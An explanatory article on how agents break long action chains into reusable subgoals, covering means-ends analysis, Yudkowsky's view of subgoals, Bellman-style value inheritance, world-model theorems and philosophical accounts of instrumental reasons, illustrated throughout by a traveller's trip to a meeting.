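# How an agent breaks a long chain of action into subgoals it can reuse

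## Goals, subgoals and chains of cause and effect

A subgoal is an intermediate state that an agent aims for because it expects that state to lead to something it wants. For example, a cook who wants dinner on the table at eight aims to have the oven hot by seven. Philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists have all studied how agents divide distant goals into subgoals. In artificial intelligence, this work dates back to the 1950s, when some of the first problem-solving programs worked by generating subgoals.

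A state is the condition of the world at some moment, or as much of it as matters to the problem, and an action turns one state into another. A causal chain is a sequence of events in which each helps to bring about the next. Each step is a link, which holds with some probability, rarely with certainty. A plan is a course of action, worked out in advance, that the agent expects to start such a chain. The chain ends in a final goal, an outcome the agent values for its own sake, and the subgoals lie along the way.

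Take a traveller who has to attend a meeting abroad. She lives a short walk from a railway station, the train runs to the airport, she must be at the airport by ten o'clock, and the plane lands in the city where the meeting takes place:

home → station → airport by ten → plane → meeting

The meeting counts as her final goal here, although in real life she would probably want it for the sake of a contract or a salary. The three states in the middle are subgoals. She wants to be at the airport at ten in the morning only so that she can catch the plane.

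Suppose the traveller has no subgoals and only considers what she could do next. She could walk, call a taxi, wait for a bus or go back to bed. Each action leads to a new state with its own possible actions, and each of those leads to further states. Together they form a search tree, with the present state at the root and a branch for every possible action at every state. A plan is a path from the root to a state in which the goal holds. The tree grows very quickly with the length of the plan, so the traveller needs a way to tell which few branches are worth considering.

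### Means-ends analysis

The General Problem Solver (GPS), which Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon created at the RAND Corporation in 1957, was an early and influential program that broke problems into subgoals. The user described the objects in a problem and the operations available on them, and GPS applied the same strategy, means-ends analysis, to every problem. In means-ends analysis, the program compares the present state with the goal, finds a difference, and picks an action that reduces that kind of difference. If the action's preconditions (the conditions that must hold before it can be performed) are not yet met, meeting them becomes the next subgoal, and the program repeats the process for that subgoal.

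The largest difference between the traveller's present state and her goal is several hundred miles. Flying reduces differences of that size, but it has the precondition that she be at the airport by ten. She is at home, so being at the airport becomes a subgoal. The airport is about thirty miles away, and the train reduces that difference. To take the train, she must be at the station. She already has everything she needs to walk there, so she can set off. She finds the steps in roughly the reverse of the order in which she will carry them out.

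GPS did this with symbols. The reference article *General Problem Solver (A. Newell & H. Simon)* includes a trace of the program working on a small logic exercise. At one point GPS has reached "(P or Q) and R" and needs "(Q or P) and R", so it sets the goal of transforming the first expression into the second. This leads to a subgoal of reducing the difference between the left-hand parts, which leads to a subgoal of applying a rule that swaps the two terms. Before applying the rule, GPS sets one more subgoal, to put the left-hand part into the form the rule requires. The left-hand part already has that form, so GPS applies the rule, finds the result identical to the target, and stops. Slightly earlier in the trace, GPS generates a goal and then rejects it because it is no easier than a previous one. This check matters because breaking a problem into subproblems doesn't help if they are as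 hard as the original.

Means-ends analysis depends on having a list of actions and knowing which differences each one reduces. LibreTexts' *Problem Solving as a Search Problem*, a textbook chapter, describes the method as creating subgoals until one of them can be reached directly. It gives the example of a student, Knut, who must form an opinion and write an essay on it. No predefined operation produces an opinion, so the method is of little use here. Psychologists have nonetheless thought it applies well beyond logic exercises. Anderson (1993), in *Problem Solving and Learning*, held that Newell and Simon's analysis of means-ends problem solving can describe the structure of human cognition in general. He added that it needs a notion of strength to explain why people's performance varies and improves with practice.

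### Subgoals as regularities

Means-ends analysis gives an agent a way to find subgoals but doesn't specify what a subgoal is. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an artificial intelligence theorist at the Singularity Institute (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), held that for a well-designed agent, a subgoal is a pattern in which actions lead to value. An agent that adopts a subgoal acquires a belief about that pattern rather than a new desire. On this account, the traveller who plans to go through the airport believes that going there will help her reach her meeting, but she doesn't acquire a separate desire for the airport.

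Yudkowsky arrived at the claim through arguments on a mailing list about what an advanced machine would want. In *Re: Why would AI want to be friendly?* (2000), he complained that other contributors were confusing final goals, which he called supergoals, with subgoals. He wrote that the designers of a sufficiently intelligent machine can tell it what to achieve but not how, since it will choose its own intermediate steps. Three weeks later, in *Frontiers of Friendly AI* (2000), he gave the first statement of what those steps are, writing that the subgoals of such a machine have "no programmatic status". The program doesn't store a separate set of things to want. It only projects how events will lead to the final goal, and subgoals are points that this projection often passes through.

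*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), a book-length design study, gives the fullest early account of subgoals. It describes a subgoal as a way station, such as getting into the car in order to drive to work. Way stations are useful because some parts of a problem can be solved in isolation from the rest. The study also defines an ideal, the "cleanly causal goal system", whose decisions, final goals and beliefs describe it completely. In such a system, "being at the airport by ten is a subgoal" means exactly the same as "being at the airport by ten is likely to lead to the meeting".

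This affects behaviour. Suppose the organisers cancel the meeting at eight o'clock. The traveller would still feel some pull towards the airport if being there were a desire in its own right, but if her wish was only a belief about what leads to the meeting, she has no reason left to go and unpacks. Her subgoals can also change while her goal stays fixed. A railway strike removes the station from them and may add the taxi rank instead. Yudkowsky therefore expected subgoals to change as readily as the world does, even in an agent whose final goals never change.

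The best-known formulation is in Yudkowsky's *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002), printed in 2007 as a chapter of *Artificial General Intelligence*. He considers an agent reasoning that action A leads to B, B to C, C to D, and so on to an outcome Z that it values for its own sake. Rethinking the whole chain for every choice would be wasteful and usually unnecessary, because actions that lead to B mostly lead on through the chain to Z. The agent can therefore ask which of several candidate states is most likely to lead to C, or which states are together sufficient for D, without reconsidering the rest of the chain. The traveller deciding between walking and cycling to the station only needs to know which will get her to the train, and can ignore the meeting.

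Yudkowsky places the regularity both in the structure of events and in the problem as the agent meets it. The regularity in events makes the local question safe to ask. Someone who reaches the station in time for the train is in nearly the same position with respect to the meeting whether they walked or cycled. If the railway company had admitted only cyclists to the airport train, the station would have been a poor subgoal, however convenient it was to think about. Yudkowsky uses the word "mostly" and describes the regularity as imperfect, and how much value the agent may pass back along the chain depends on how reliably each step leads to the next.

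All this is conceptual analysis with no experiments behind it, and Yudkowsky later thought less of the paper's method. In his retrospective essay *My Naturalistic Awakening*, he recalled that he had been writing about the evolutionary psychology of human intelligence while believing that he was writing about artificial intelligence. This does not seem to weaken the claim about subgoals much, because that claim rests on the structure of prediction and choice and would apply to any agent that picks actions for their expected results.

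### Describing an agent without subgoals

If subgoals are only patterns in what leads to what, we should be able to describe an agent's choices without mentioning them. Yudkowsky (2001) accepted this and made it central in the definitions he posted to the mailing list in *Re: ethics is knowable*. He wrote that one can always view an ideal goal system as having no subgoals, only individual decisions, each based on a prediction of whether it will achieve the final goals in the long run.

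Suppose the traveller wakes at six with unlimited capacity for thought. For every action open to her, she works out everything that might follow and how probable it is, including what she would go on to do in each case. She then takes the action that gives her the highest chance of attending the meeting. She never has to aim at the airport, which appears in her predictions as a place she will probably pass through. An unattributed message in the thread *Re: Why would AI want to be friendly?* (2000) had already made this point, arguing that people work with subgoals because they are not clever enough to consider their highest goals directly, and that an ideal machine would behave as if it had compared all possible actions by brute force, whatever went on inside it.

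An agent with subgoals should be judged against an agent without them. Where the two choose differently, the first agent's subgoals have led it to the wrong choice. Subgoals save computation, but they require what Yudkowsky described as additional cognitive complexity. The agent has to remember what each subgoal is for and notice when that reason no longer applies.

No actual agent can do without some form of subgoal. Yudkowsky took the chess computer Deep Blue as his test case because it relied on brute force and did not divide the game into subgoals. Even Deep Blue scored positions by counting pieces and checking for strategic features, which have value in chess only as a means to winning. He noted that a machine examining a billion moves per second still falls far short of following every position to a known win or loss.

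Time causes a similar difficulty in everyday planning. Yudkowsky observed that an agent can test each of twenty possible actions by predicting its results, but once it must also choose when to act, the options form a continuum and it cannot test them one by one. He recommends backward chaining, in which the agent reasons from a goal to the conditions that would bring it about. Instead of trying out departure times, the traveller starts from the subgoal of being at the airport by ten o'clock. She subtracts an hour for the train, finds one that leaves at 8:50, subtracts ten minutes for the walk, and knows that she must leave the house by 8:40.

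One of Yudkowsky's own examples suggests that limited knowledge, as well as limited computation, gives an agent reason to keep a well-tried intermediate aim. Some people always leave for the airport half an hour early, whether or not they foresee a delay. Yudkowsky defends the habit partly because a traveller who arrives half an hour early loses only half an hour, while one who arrives half an hour late loses the ticket. He also defends it partly because the traveller's picture of the world is incomplete. She would never think to estimate the probability of twisting her ankle in the terminal, for example. More calculation won't correct that omission unless her model also includes some general allowance for mishaps.

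### The dispute over the terms

In June 2001 Yudkowsky posted definitions of four terms to counter an argument he often heard, in which someone shows that X is a means to Y and concludes that everyone ought to do X. That conclusion follows only if Y is worth having. "Parent goal" and "child goal" describe how one goal relates to another. For example, reaching the airport is a child goal of catching the plane and a parent goal of reaching the station. "Supergoal" and "subgoal" classify a state by whether it is desirable for itself or only for what it leads to. The definitions met resistance as soon as he posted them.

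In *Re: ethics is knowable*, Max More (2001) said that he would use "supergoal" to mean only a higher-level goal, and doubted whether any goals were desirable in themselves. Yudkowsky (2001), replying under the same title, asked where the chain of parent and child goals would then end. If each state is wanted only because it leads to the next, there is no source for the value that is supposed to pass along the chain. This is a good argument that an agent of the kind Yudkowsky defines needs a final goal, but it does not show that humans are agents of that kind.

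Hal Finney (2001), under the same heading, pressed both points harder. He objected that "supergoal" and "subgoal" were established terms in artificial intelligence, that they meant roughly what Yudkowsky called parent and child goals, and that private definitions would cause confusion. He also doubted that the new distinction was well defined. Bacteria and plants have goals without having minds, so he asked why some goals should become desirable in themselves when a mind evolves. He suggested that perhaps everything people do comes down to survival and the spread of their genes. He added that people are often wrong about their own motives, and that someone may sincerely regard an aim as worthwhile in itself while pursuing it to attract a mate. Finney thought the older, relative sense was enough, since a higher goal need only justify a lower one.

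Yudkowsky (2001) replied to Finney that the field had always used these terms in two senses and that he was separating them. One can ask what a system's supergoals are, but asking for its parent goals makes sense only in relation to a particular goal. GPS supports this distinction to some extent. Nearly every goal in its traces is the child of another, but the problem the user typed in has no parent, and the other goals serve only to solve that problem.

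He distinguished behaviour that steers towards a result from thinking that represents the result. Thermostats and bacteria steer towards results without representing them. Evolution "aims" at reproduction only in this sense, and it gave people a desire for sex rather than a desire to reproduce, which is why they use contraception. When a person's aim seems to hide a wish to attract a mate, the aim is a subgoal if that wish exists somewhere in the person's mind, perhaps unconsciously. If attracting mates only explains why selection favoured the aim in the person's ancestors, it may be a final goal with an evolutionary history.

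Other contributors took positions in between. Lee Corbin (2001), also in *Re: ethics is knowable*, allowed that a single-celled paramecium might have parent and child goals, but reserved final goals for creatures with minds, which can form the abstract idea of a goal. Anders Sandberg (2001), in the same discussion, drew on reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards how to act. He described subgoals as the local aims, such as going through a door, that the agent's learned rule of action sets up in the course of maximising value. Apart from the terminology, this is close to Yudkowsky's view.

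Finney's last objection still has some force. The answer depends on what a person's mind represents, and that may be very hard to find out. Yudkowsky conceded as much a week later in *Creating Friendly AI*, where he wrote that people have no clear level at which to locate their final goals, which could be taken to be declared principles, emotions, or pleasure and pain. He also noted that most commuters get into the car by reflex, and would begin to treat doing so as a subgoal only if something went wrong, such as losing the keys, and they had to consider the train.

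## How a subgoal takes its value from the final goal

To choose between a train and a taxi, the traveller needs to know how much each intermediate state is worth to her. In section 2.7.4 of the 2002 paper, Yudkowsky adopts the classical rule. An event's total utility is its intrinsic utility (its worth to the agent in itself) plus the intrinsic utilities of the later events the agent expects it to lead to, each multiplied by its probability. The sum includes indirect consequences and counts harms as negative.

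Suppose the meeting is worth 100 to the traveller and she values nothing on the way for its own sake. Three steps remain from the station: reaching the airport by train by ten o'clock, getting from there onto the plane, and reaching the meeting by plane. Each step succeeds nine times in ten, so her chance of attending is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.729, which makes the station worth 72.9. The station gets all of this value from the meeting through inheritance of value, which means it is worth something only to the extent that she predicts it will lead to something she values.

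The figure of 72.9 combines what she wants with what she believes. Yudkowsky separates the two in *Creating Friendly AI* by imagining a planet where two political parties, the Dexters and the Sinisters, fight over which side of the road to drive on. Both want fewer accidents, but the Dexters believe that driving on the right prevents them, and the Sinisters believe that driving on the left does. Accident statistics could settle the dispute without changing what anyone ultimately wants.

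### Working back from the meeting

Applied directly, the rule makes the agent look ahead from each state to everything that might follow. In the 1950s the American mathematician Richard Bellman developed a method that looks only one step ahead at a time. It rests on what is now called the Bellman equation:

V(s) = R(s) + maxₐ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

- s is the present state, and V(s) is its value: how much of the final goal the agent can expect to obtain from s onward.
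- R(s) is what the state is worth in itself, which is 100 for the meeting and 0 for the other states here. A fare or a wasted hour would enter as a negative number.
- a is an action open to the agent in s, and P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that taking it leads to the next state s′.
- Σ adds up the results over all the possible next states, and max picks the action for which that sum is highest.

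Textbook formulas usually multiply V(s′) by a discount factor, a number a little below 1, so that later rewards count for less. The traveller can leave it out because the plan covers only a single morning.

V appears on both sides of the equation, so she needs a state whose value she already knows. The chain ends at the meeting, which is worth 100, and she works backwards from there. We assume for now that she gets nothing if a link fails.

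| State | Action | Chance of reaching the next state | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting | none | none | 100 |
| Plane | stay aboard | 0.9 (meeting) | 90 |
| Airport by ten | board | 0.9 (plane) | 81 |
| Station, in time for the train | take the train | 0.9 (airport by ten) | 72.9 |
| Home | walk | 0.95 (station in time) | 69.3 |
| Home | call a taxi | 0.8 (airport by ten) | 64.8 |

At home she has two options. Walking is worth 0.95 × 72.9, or about 69.3, and taking a taxi straight to the airport is worth 0.8 × 81, or 64.8. She walks, and the value of being at home is the higher of the two, 69.3.

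Missing the train need not end the trip, because she could still take a taxi from the station rank. If the taxi has a 0.4 probability of reaching the airport by ten, then being on the platform after the train has gone is worth 0.4 × 81, or 32.4. Walking has a 5 per cent chance of leaving her there, so this fallback adds 1.6 to the value of walking and brings it to 70.9. The sum over next states includes such fallbacks automatically, whereas multiplying probabilities along a single chain leaves them out.

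### One number for everything that follows

The station's value of 72.9 covers the train, the check-in and the flight, so she can work it out once and reuse it for every way of getting to the station. If cycling has a 0.97 probability of getting her there in time, she multiplies 72.9 by 0.97 instead of 0.95. She can choose between walking and cycling without this value, but she needs it to compare either of them with the taxi, which goes through different states.

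The Markov property makes this possible. It holds when, given the present state, knowing earlier events would not help the agent predict what will follow. Whether it holds depends on how the agent describes its states, and a description that treats situations with different prospects as the same state will give a misleading value.

She must also avoid counting the meeting twice. Yudkowsky's rule adds up the intrinsic utilities of all later events, while the Bellman equation uses total value, but only that of the next state. For the airport, the first gives 0.81 × 100 and the second gives 0.9 × 90, which are both 81. If she mixes the two and adds up the total values of all later states, she gets 0.9 × 90 plus 0.81 × 100, or 162, which would make the airport worth more than the meeting it leads to. This sum counts the meeting twice because the plane's value of 90 comes entirely from the expected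 value of the meeting.

The mistake grows with the number of links, so it can change what she does. Suppose a new road gives the taxi a 0.95 chance of reaching the airport by ten. The taxi is now worth about 77, and she should take it. The mixed sum counts the meeting once per link, which gives about 231 for the taxi's three links and 277 for the four links that begin with the walk. Using that sum, she would walk, and she would generally favour routes with more stops. Designers can cause a similar distortion by giving a learning agent a bonus for each subgoal it reaches.

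### Two differences between planning and prediction

Yudkowsky treats a subgoal as a belief about what leads to what, but he also identifies ways planning differs from prediction. Two of these differences affect how value passes along a chain.

On the train, the traveller can read or sleep. Either way, she has a 90% chance of reaching the airport by ten, so someone predicting whether she will arrive can be fairly confident. But Yudkowsky points out that in planning the trip, an action gains no value from an outcome that would be just as likely without it. Reading on the train is therefore not a subgoal of attending the meeting, even though a traveller who is reading is very well placed to attend it.

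This is consistent with the classical rule, which assigns 72.9 to the state of reading on the train, because the rule measures how good her position is, whereas a choice depends on the difference between her options. Walking to the station gains her 69.3 compared with staying in bed, but only 4.5 compared with calling a taxi. If the taxi became unavailable, walking would be no more likely to get her to the meeting, but she would lose far more by not walking.

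The other difference concerns signs. Suppose the airline flies on 90 per cent of mornings, and the departures board shows "on time" on 95 per cent of the mornings when the plane flies and 10 per cent of those when it doesn't. When the traveller sees "on time", the probability that the plane will fly rises to almost 99 per cent. But if a friend in the control room switched the board to "on time" for her, the probability would stay at 90 per cent, because the airline's decision causes both the flight and the message, and changing the message doesn't affect the decision.

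Value therefore passes back only along causal links. In Yudkowsky's version, where C causes both A and B, actions that produce A without going through C are unlikely to affect B. So the P in the Bellman equation must mean the probability of the next state if the agent performs the action. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes this as P(s′ | s, do(a)) to distinguish it from the probability of the next state when someone merely observes the action.

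An agent that learns by watching can easily mistake something that predicts the goal for something that causes it. Passengers who stroll to the gate may catch their flights more often than passengers who run, because the strollers arrived early. A late traveller who copied them would miss her plane. Yudkowsky thinks that acting reveals real causes better than observing does, since an action meant to change one event rarely also changes the hidden cause it shares with another. He allows that some actions do change both, especially in economic and psychological experiments.

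### Values computed from a model and values learned by trial

The traveller needed all the link probabilities before she could work out her table. An agent that has them has a model of its world, and methods that use one are called model-based. Model-free methods learn the values directly from experience. A standard one, temporal-difference learning, adjusts the value of each state after every step:

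V(s) ← V(s) + α [R(s) + V(s′) − V(s)]

Here s′ is the state that followed, and α is a learning rate between 0 and 1. The bracket is the difference between what the agent just found and what it expected.

Suppose the traveller knows only that the meeting is worth 100, starts with every other value at zero, uses a learning rate of 0.5 and makes the trip successfully several times. On the first trip only the plane gains value, rising to 50, because it is the only state followed by something she already values. Each later trip carries value one state further back, so the airport rises to 25 on the second trip, the station to 12.5 on the third and her home to 6.25 on the fourth. With enough trips, failures included, and a learning rate that shrinks over time, the values approach those in the table for the route she takes, and she never has to estimate a probability.

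This puts her at a disadvantage when something changes. If she reads that the trains are on strike, a model lets her set one probability to zero and recompute everything before she gets out of bed. With learned values alone, she still values the station at 72.9, and lowers that to about 36 only after she has waited there in vain. A change of goal is a bigger problem, because a learned value combines what she wants with how the world works, and she can't separate the two. But a wrong model gives wrong values, and accurate models of real environments are hard to learn.

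### Richens's theorem

Researchers have long disagreed about how far an agent can get without a model of the world. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behaviour needs no internal representation of it. But *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent competent at a wide enough range of goals must have acquired an internal model of the world.

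The theorem assumes a world with finitely many states, at least two actions, and transition probabilities that stay fixed over time. Every state must be reachable from every other, and the agent must observe the state fully. The agent is a deterministic policy, which is a rule that takes a goal and the history so far and returns an action. A goal is a sequence of subgoals to achieve in order, or a choice between such sequences. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine in a series of steps or find an engineer and alert them. A goal's depth is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence.

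The agent also has to be competent. For every goal up to depth n, its probability of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best that any policy could achieve, where δ is its failure rate. It then follows that an outsider can estimate every transition probability P from the agent's choices alone, with an error of at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The estimate becomes more accurate as the chains of subgoals get longer. If the traveller's train has a 0.9 chance of arriving in time and δ is 0.1, the error is at most 0.14 for goals of depth 11 and 0.045 for depth 101. For rare events, the error can still be large compared with the probability, and the agent may know little about them.

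In the proof that Cifuentes (2026) lays out in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, the agent makes a kind of bet. Suppose an agent must take the train on ten mornings, and its first action commits it to one of two goals: that the train arrives in time on at most k mornings, or on more than k. If the true probability that the train arrives in time on a given morning is 0.9, "more than 8" succeeds about 74 per cent of the time and "more than 9" only 35 per cent. A perfectly competent agent therefore bets on "more than k" up to k = 8 and switches at k = 9. An outsider who sees where it switches can infer that the probability is about 0.9. An imperfect agent may switch slightly too early or too late, which is why δ appears in the bound.

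The result requires chains of subgoals. Richens and colleagues proved separately that when a goal must be reached immediately after the first action, even an optimal agent's choices give no information about the transition probabilities.

They also tested the method on a randomly generated world of 20 states and 5 actions, training agents on records of random behaviour. All the agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's competence assumption. The method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which shrank with depth at about the rate the theorem gives. This suggests the assumption is stronger than necessary, at least in a small world.

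*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) supports this with a proof that assumes only good average performance on the test goals and allows the agent to choose at random. If choosing an action counts as an intervention in Pearl's sense, the recovered probabilities are the causal ones that the Bellman equation requires. They don't settle counterfactual questions, such as whether the traveller would have caught today's plane if she had taken the taxi.

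The assumption of full observation is harder to remove. Nayebi notes that when an agent sees only part of the state, different hidden worlds can produce the same behaviour. Cifuentes extends the theorem to partial observation, but with goals that refer to the true states, so the agent can achieve a goal without knowing that it has. In that proof, the agent can do as well as possible by placing its bet and then moving at random. Cifuentes points out that this works because delay is not penalised, and that the result might fail if time mattered.

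Perhaps no imperfect agent can be competent at everything. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied agents that choose actions using only the current state and the goal. They proved that any such agent that is less than optimal will exceed any given failure rate below 1 on some sufficiently deep goal. This is compatible with Richens's theorem, which fixes the depth in advance, but such an agent can't meet the theorem's standard at every depth. They propose certifying an agent's knowledge one transition at a time, focusing on the transitions that decide success, such as logging in to a website. Their algorithm takes a transition's true probability as an input and checks the agent's behaviour against it, so it suits an auditor who already knows that part of the world.

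Richens and colleagues prove that a general agent's policy contains enough information to reconstruct a model, which is a narrower result than their conclusion that there is no model-free path to general agents. They don't claim that the agent uses the model to plan, and the agent might still have acquired it by a model-free method. The theorem also doesn't apply to someone who has learned the values for a single trip. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment (2026)* calls the theorem's class of goals unnatural, and notes that a policy optimal for one reward function holds only partial information about its world. The traveller's four learned numbers also hold only partial information.

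### Reasons for ends and reasons for means

Philosophers ask a similar question about reasons, such as whether someone with a reason to attend a meeting also has a reason to take the train there. Raz (2005), in *The Myth of Instrumental Rationality*, defends a "facilitative principle". When someone has a reason for an action, and no competing reason defeats it, she has reason to carry out any one of the plans that would make the action possible, but only one. She has a reason to go by train and a reason to go by taxi, but no reason to do both.

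According to Raz, an agent has reason to take a step in a plan only if the agent is pursuing the plan and the plan still has a reasonable chance of working. In his example, he has a reason to visit his grandmother on Easter Island today, and therefore a reason to buy a plane ticket. An air strike removes the reason to buy the ticket but leaves the reason to visit her. In Bellman equation terms, P has fallen to zero while R is unchanged. Raz also observes that plans have advantages and drawbacks of their own, so the reason for a plan can be weaker or stronger than the reason for the action it serves.

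Raz's account differs from the calculation on where the value comes from. A would-be murderer can work out the value of buying poison the same way the traveller works out the value of the train. Raz denies that this gives the murderer any reason to buy it, because making something one's goal doesn't create a reason to pursue it. *Instrumental Rationality* restates this in answer to critics and adds that Raz's principle concerns only reasons that derive from other reasons. The Bellman equation takes R as given, so it can't show whether the final goal is worth pursuing.

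A murderer who fails to buy the poison he believes he needs seems to be making a mistake. Broome, in *Have We Reason to Do as Rationality Requires?*, expresses this as a requirement of consistency: anyone who intends an end and believes some means to be necessary for it must intend the means. The murderer can satisfy the requirement by giving up the murder. If he still intends it and believes he needs the poison, he is inconsistent in not intending to buy it, whether or not he has a reason to.

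Broome's requirement covers only necessary means, and most subgoals are not necessary. Taking the train isn't necessary, because she could take a taxi, and it isn't sufficient, because the flight may be cancelled. Niko Kolodny's chapter *Instrumental Reasons* (2018) covers such cases by allowing a reason for an end to pass to a means that makes the end more likely.

"More likely" needs a point of comparison. Some philosophers compare each means with the worst thing the agent could do. Both the train and the taxi give the traveller a better chance of attending than staying in bed does, so she has a reason for each, as Raz would say. Only the route that begins with the walk gives her a better chance than the best alternative to it. The first comparison is better suited to saying what she has reasons for, and the second to saying what she should do.

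In some versions of the principle, it is also the case that only final reasons, those that don't derive from other reasons, pass to means. This has the same effect as summing only intrinsic utilities. The reason to attend the meeting counts once in favour of taking the train, and the derived reasons to get to the airport and catch the plane add nothing to it.

Philosophers disagree about whether an agent ought to take even a necessary means when she may not follow through. Suppose the traveller ought to attend the meeting and must buy a non-refundable ticket to do so, but will oversleep. One natural principle says she ought to buy the ticket, because she ought to do whatever is necessary for what she ought to do. Actualists object that what she ought to do now depends on what she would actually do later, and buying the ticket would only waste her money. White (2016), in *Transmission Failures*,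 argues that Benjamin Kiesewetter's defence of the principle against such counterexamples fails because it relies on assumptions that hold only with qualifications. *Intention and Prediction in Means End Reasoning* (2020) likewise calls a necessary but insufficient means pointless for someone who doesn't intend to pursue the end.

The Bellman equation makes the disagreement precise, because its max assumes that the agent will choose the best action at every later state. If the ticket costs 10 on the traveller's scale, buying it and then acting well is worth 69.3 − 10 = 59.3. If we replace the max with what she will actually do, buying the ticket is worth −10, so she is better off keeping her money. Both calculations are correct, but the first is useful to her only if she can still make sure that she gets up.

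## When value passes along the whole chain and when it does not

The traveller valued the station by multiplying the probabilities of the remaining links. This is correct only if each link is as likely to succeed as she thinks, however she arrived at it. A plan can fail nearly every time even if each link is likely to succeed on its own, because the way she completes one link may make the next much less likely to succeed.

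Let a be an action she is considering, B an intermediate state and Z the outcome she wants, and suppose for now that she can reach Z only through B. The definition of conditional probability gives

P(Z | a) = P(B | a) × P(Z | B, a)

This holds in any world, but it is no help to an agent with subgoals. The last factor still mentions a, so she needs a separate figure for every way of reaching B. She can drop a from it if, for every action she is comparing,

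P(Z | B, a) = P(Z | B)

Substituting this into the first line gives the rule she has been using:

P(Z | a) = P(B | a) × P(Z | B)

Philosophers say in this case that B screens off a from Z. Once she knows that B has come about, she learns nothing more about Z by finding out how it came about. This is the Markov property applied to a single intermediate state. Hans Reichenbach coined the term "screens off" in *The Direction of Time*. For a longer chain, she repeats the substitution at each link, so every state along the way has to screen off everything before it.

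If she can also reach Z without B, the formula gains a term for the cases in which B doesn't happen (¬B):

P(Z | a) = P(B | a) P(Z | B, a) + P(¬B | a) P(Z | ¬B, a)

Failing to reach B must now screen off a as well. Suppose the traveller can join the meeting by video from her office but not from her home. If she sets out from the office and misses the plane, she can go back and attend by video, so the value of missing the plane depends on where she started. Glymour, in *As Time Goes By*, finds that Reichenbach shifts between requiring independence for all values of a variable and requiring it only for particular values. The weaker requirement is enough for a planner who gets nothing whenever she misses the subgoal.

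The traveller can also check the condition causally. Glymour, Spirtes and Scheines (1991), in *Causal inference*, state the principle that if A causes C only through a set of variables B, then A and C are statistically independent once the values of B are known. To find out whether a subgoal is safe to use, she can therefore look for another route by which her earlier choice might affect the outcome.

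### The passport

Suppose she is deciding the night before whether to leave for the airport from home or from her office. All her past trips began at home, with her passport in her bag. On nine in ten of the trips where she reached the airport, she also reached the meeting. She gets to the airport in time with probability 0.8 from home and 0.95 from the office, which is closer. But when she leaves from the office, she has her passport only one time in ten, and she can't board without it.

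| | From home | From the office |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of reaching the airport | 0.8 | 0.95 |
| Multiplied by 0.9 for the rest of the trip | 0.72 | 0.855 |
| Chance of having the passport | 1 | 0.1 |
| True chance of attending the meeting | 0.72 | 0.0855 |

If she multiplies the links, she will choose to leave from the office, where her chance of getting to the meeting is less than 9 per cent. She does reach the airport from the office 95 per cent of the time, and 0.9 is an accurate record of her past trips. But 0.9 is the probability of getting to the meeting given that she is at the airport and came from home. If she came from the office, the probability is 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.09.

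More experience alone won't correct this. Suppose she starts leaving from the office, until half of her arrivals at the airport come from there. Her record for the airport falls to the average of 0.9 and 0.09, which is 0.495. She multiplies again and gets 0.396 for home and 0.470 for the office, so she still prefers the office. As long as she treats the airport as the same state after either route, no positive value she learns for it will make her leave from home, because 0.95 times that value is always more than 0.8 times it.

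Screening off can fail slightly without leading the traveller to the wrong choice. If she carried her passport from the office with probability q, her true chance from there would be 0.855q, which is more than 0.72 whenever q is above about 0.84. If she forgot her passport one time in ten, she would overestimate her chances from the office but still be right to leave from there.

### Narrowing the description

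Yudkowsky describes this kind of failure in general terms in the 2002 paper. If B usually leads to C, and C usually leads to D, then B normally inherits the value that C has from D. But B may lead to a special case of C that does not lead to D, and then B inherits nothing. Being at the airport without a passport is one such case. He thinks such exceptions almost always exist outside pure mathematics, because a description covers many different situations and some of them lead to different results.

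His remedy is a descriptive constraint, which narrows the description of a state until the exceptions fall outside it. The traveller replaces "at the airport" with "at the airport with the passport". She reaches this state with probability 0.8 from home and 0.95 × 0.1, or 0.095, from the office. Her chance of making the meeting is then 0.9 whichever way she came. Multiplying gives the correct totals, 0.72 from home and 0.0855 from the office. The uncertainty about the passport is now included in the link to the airport, which already had a separate probability for each starting point.

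The new subgoal also helps her plan. Working back from it, she finds that she needs to get to the airport and have her passport, and she can put the passport in her office bag tonight. Her chance of attending is then 0.95 × 0.9, or 0.855, which is better than if she leaves from home. The subgoal "At the airport, having come from home" would have fixed the arithmetic equally well, but it would not have led her to this plan. Yudkowsky expects descriptive constraints to push an agent towards concepts that capture what it can predict and manipulate, and whether she has her passport is something she can predict and manipulate.

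If an agent included its whole history in the description of each state, every state would screen off the past, but no two trips would reach the same state, so the agent would have no subgoals to reuse. A narrower description is more reliable but fits fewer situations. For example, "at the airport with the passport" doesn't cover a domestic flight for which an identity card is enough, although the old subgoal, which left out the passport, did. A traveller also has to look in her bag to tell whether she has reached the narrower subgoal.

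Narrow descriptions are also harder to learn about. If the true chance of the meeting is 0.9 and she estimates it from 100 past trips, the standard error is 0.03. If she distinguishes trips by passport, luggage, season and day of the week until only nine fit the description, the standard error rises to 0.1, and she can no longer tell a good route from a fairly good one. *Abstraction Selection in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* studies an agent with this problem, which must choose a description and then acts as if the model it fitted under that description were true. Earlier theory bounds the agent's losses when the quality of the description is known, but here the agent must also estimate that quality from data.

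Besides descriptions, Yudkowsky's planner tracks side effects that block a later step and uses what he calls global heuristics, which are regularities that hold across many plans. One example is "Leave a margin for error." A planner that recognises a margin for error in a new plan can count it in the plan's favour without repeating the argument for it.

### Which differences an agent may ignore

Researchers in reinforcement learning call this problem state abstraction. An abstraction is a function φ that maps each detailed state to a coarser one. It might map thousands of states to "at the airport", even though they differ in the traveller's clothes, her luggage and the contents of her bag. The problem is deciding which of these differences φ can safely ignore.

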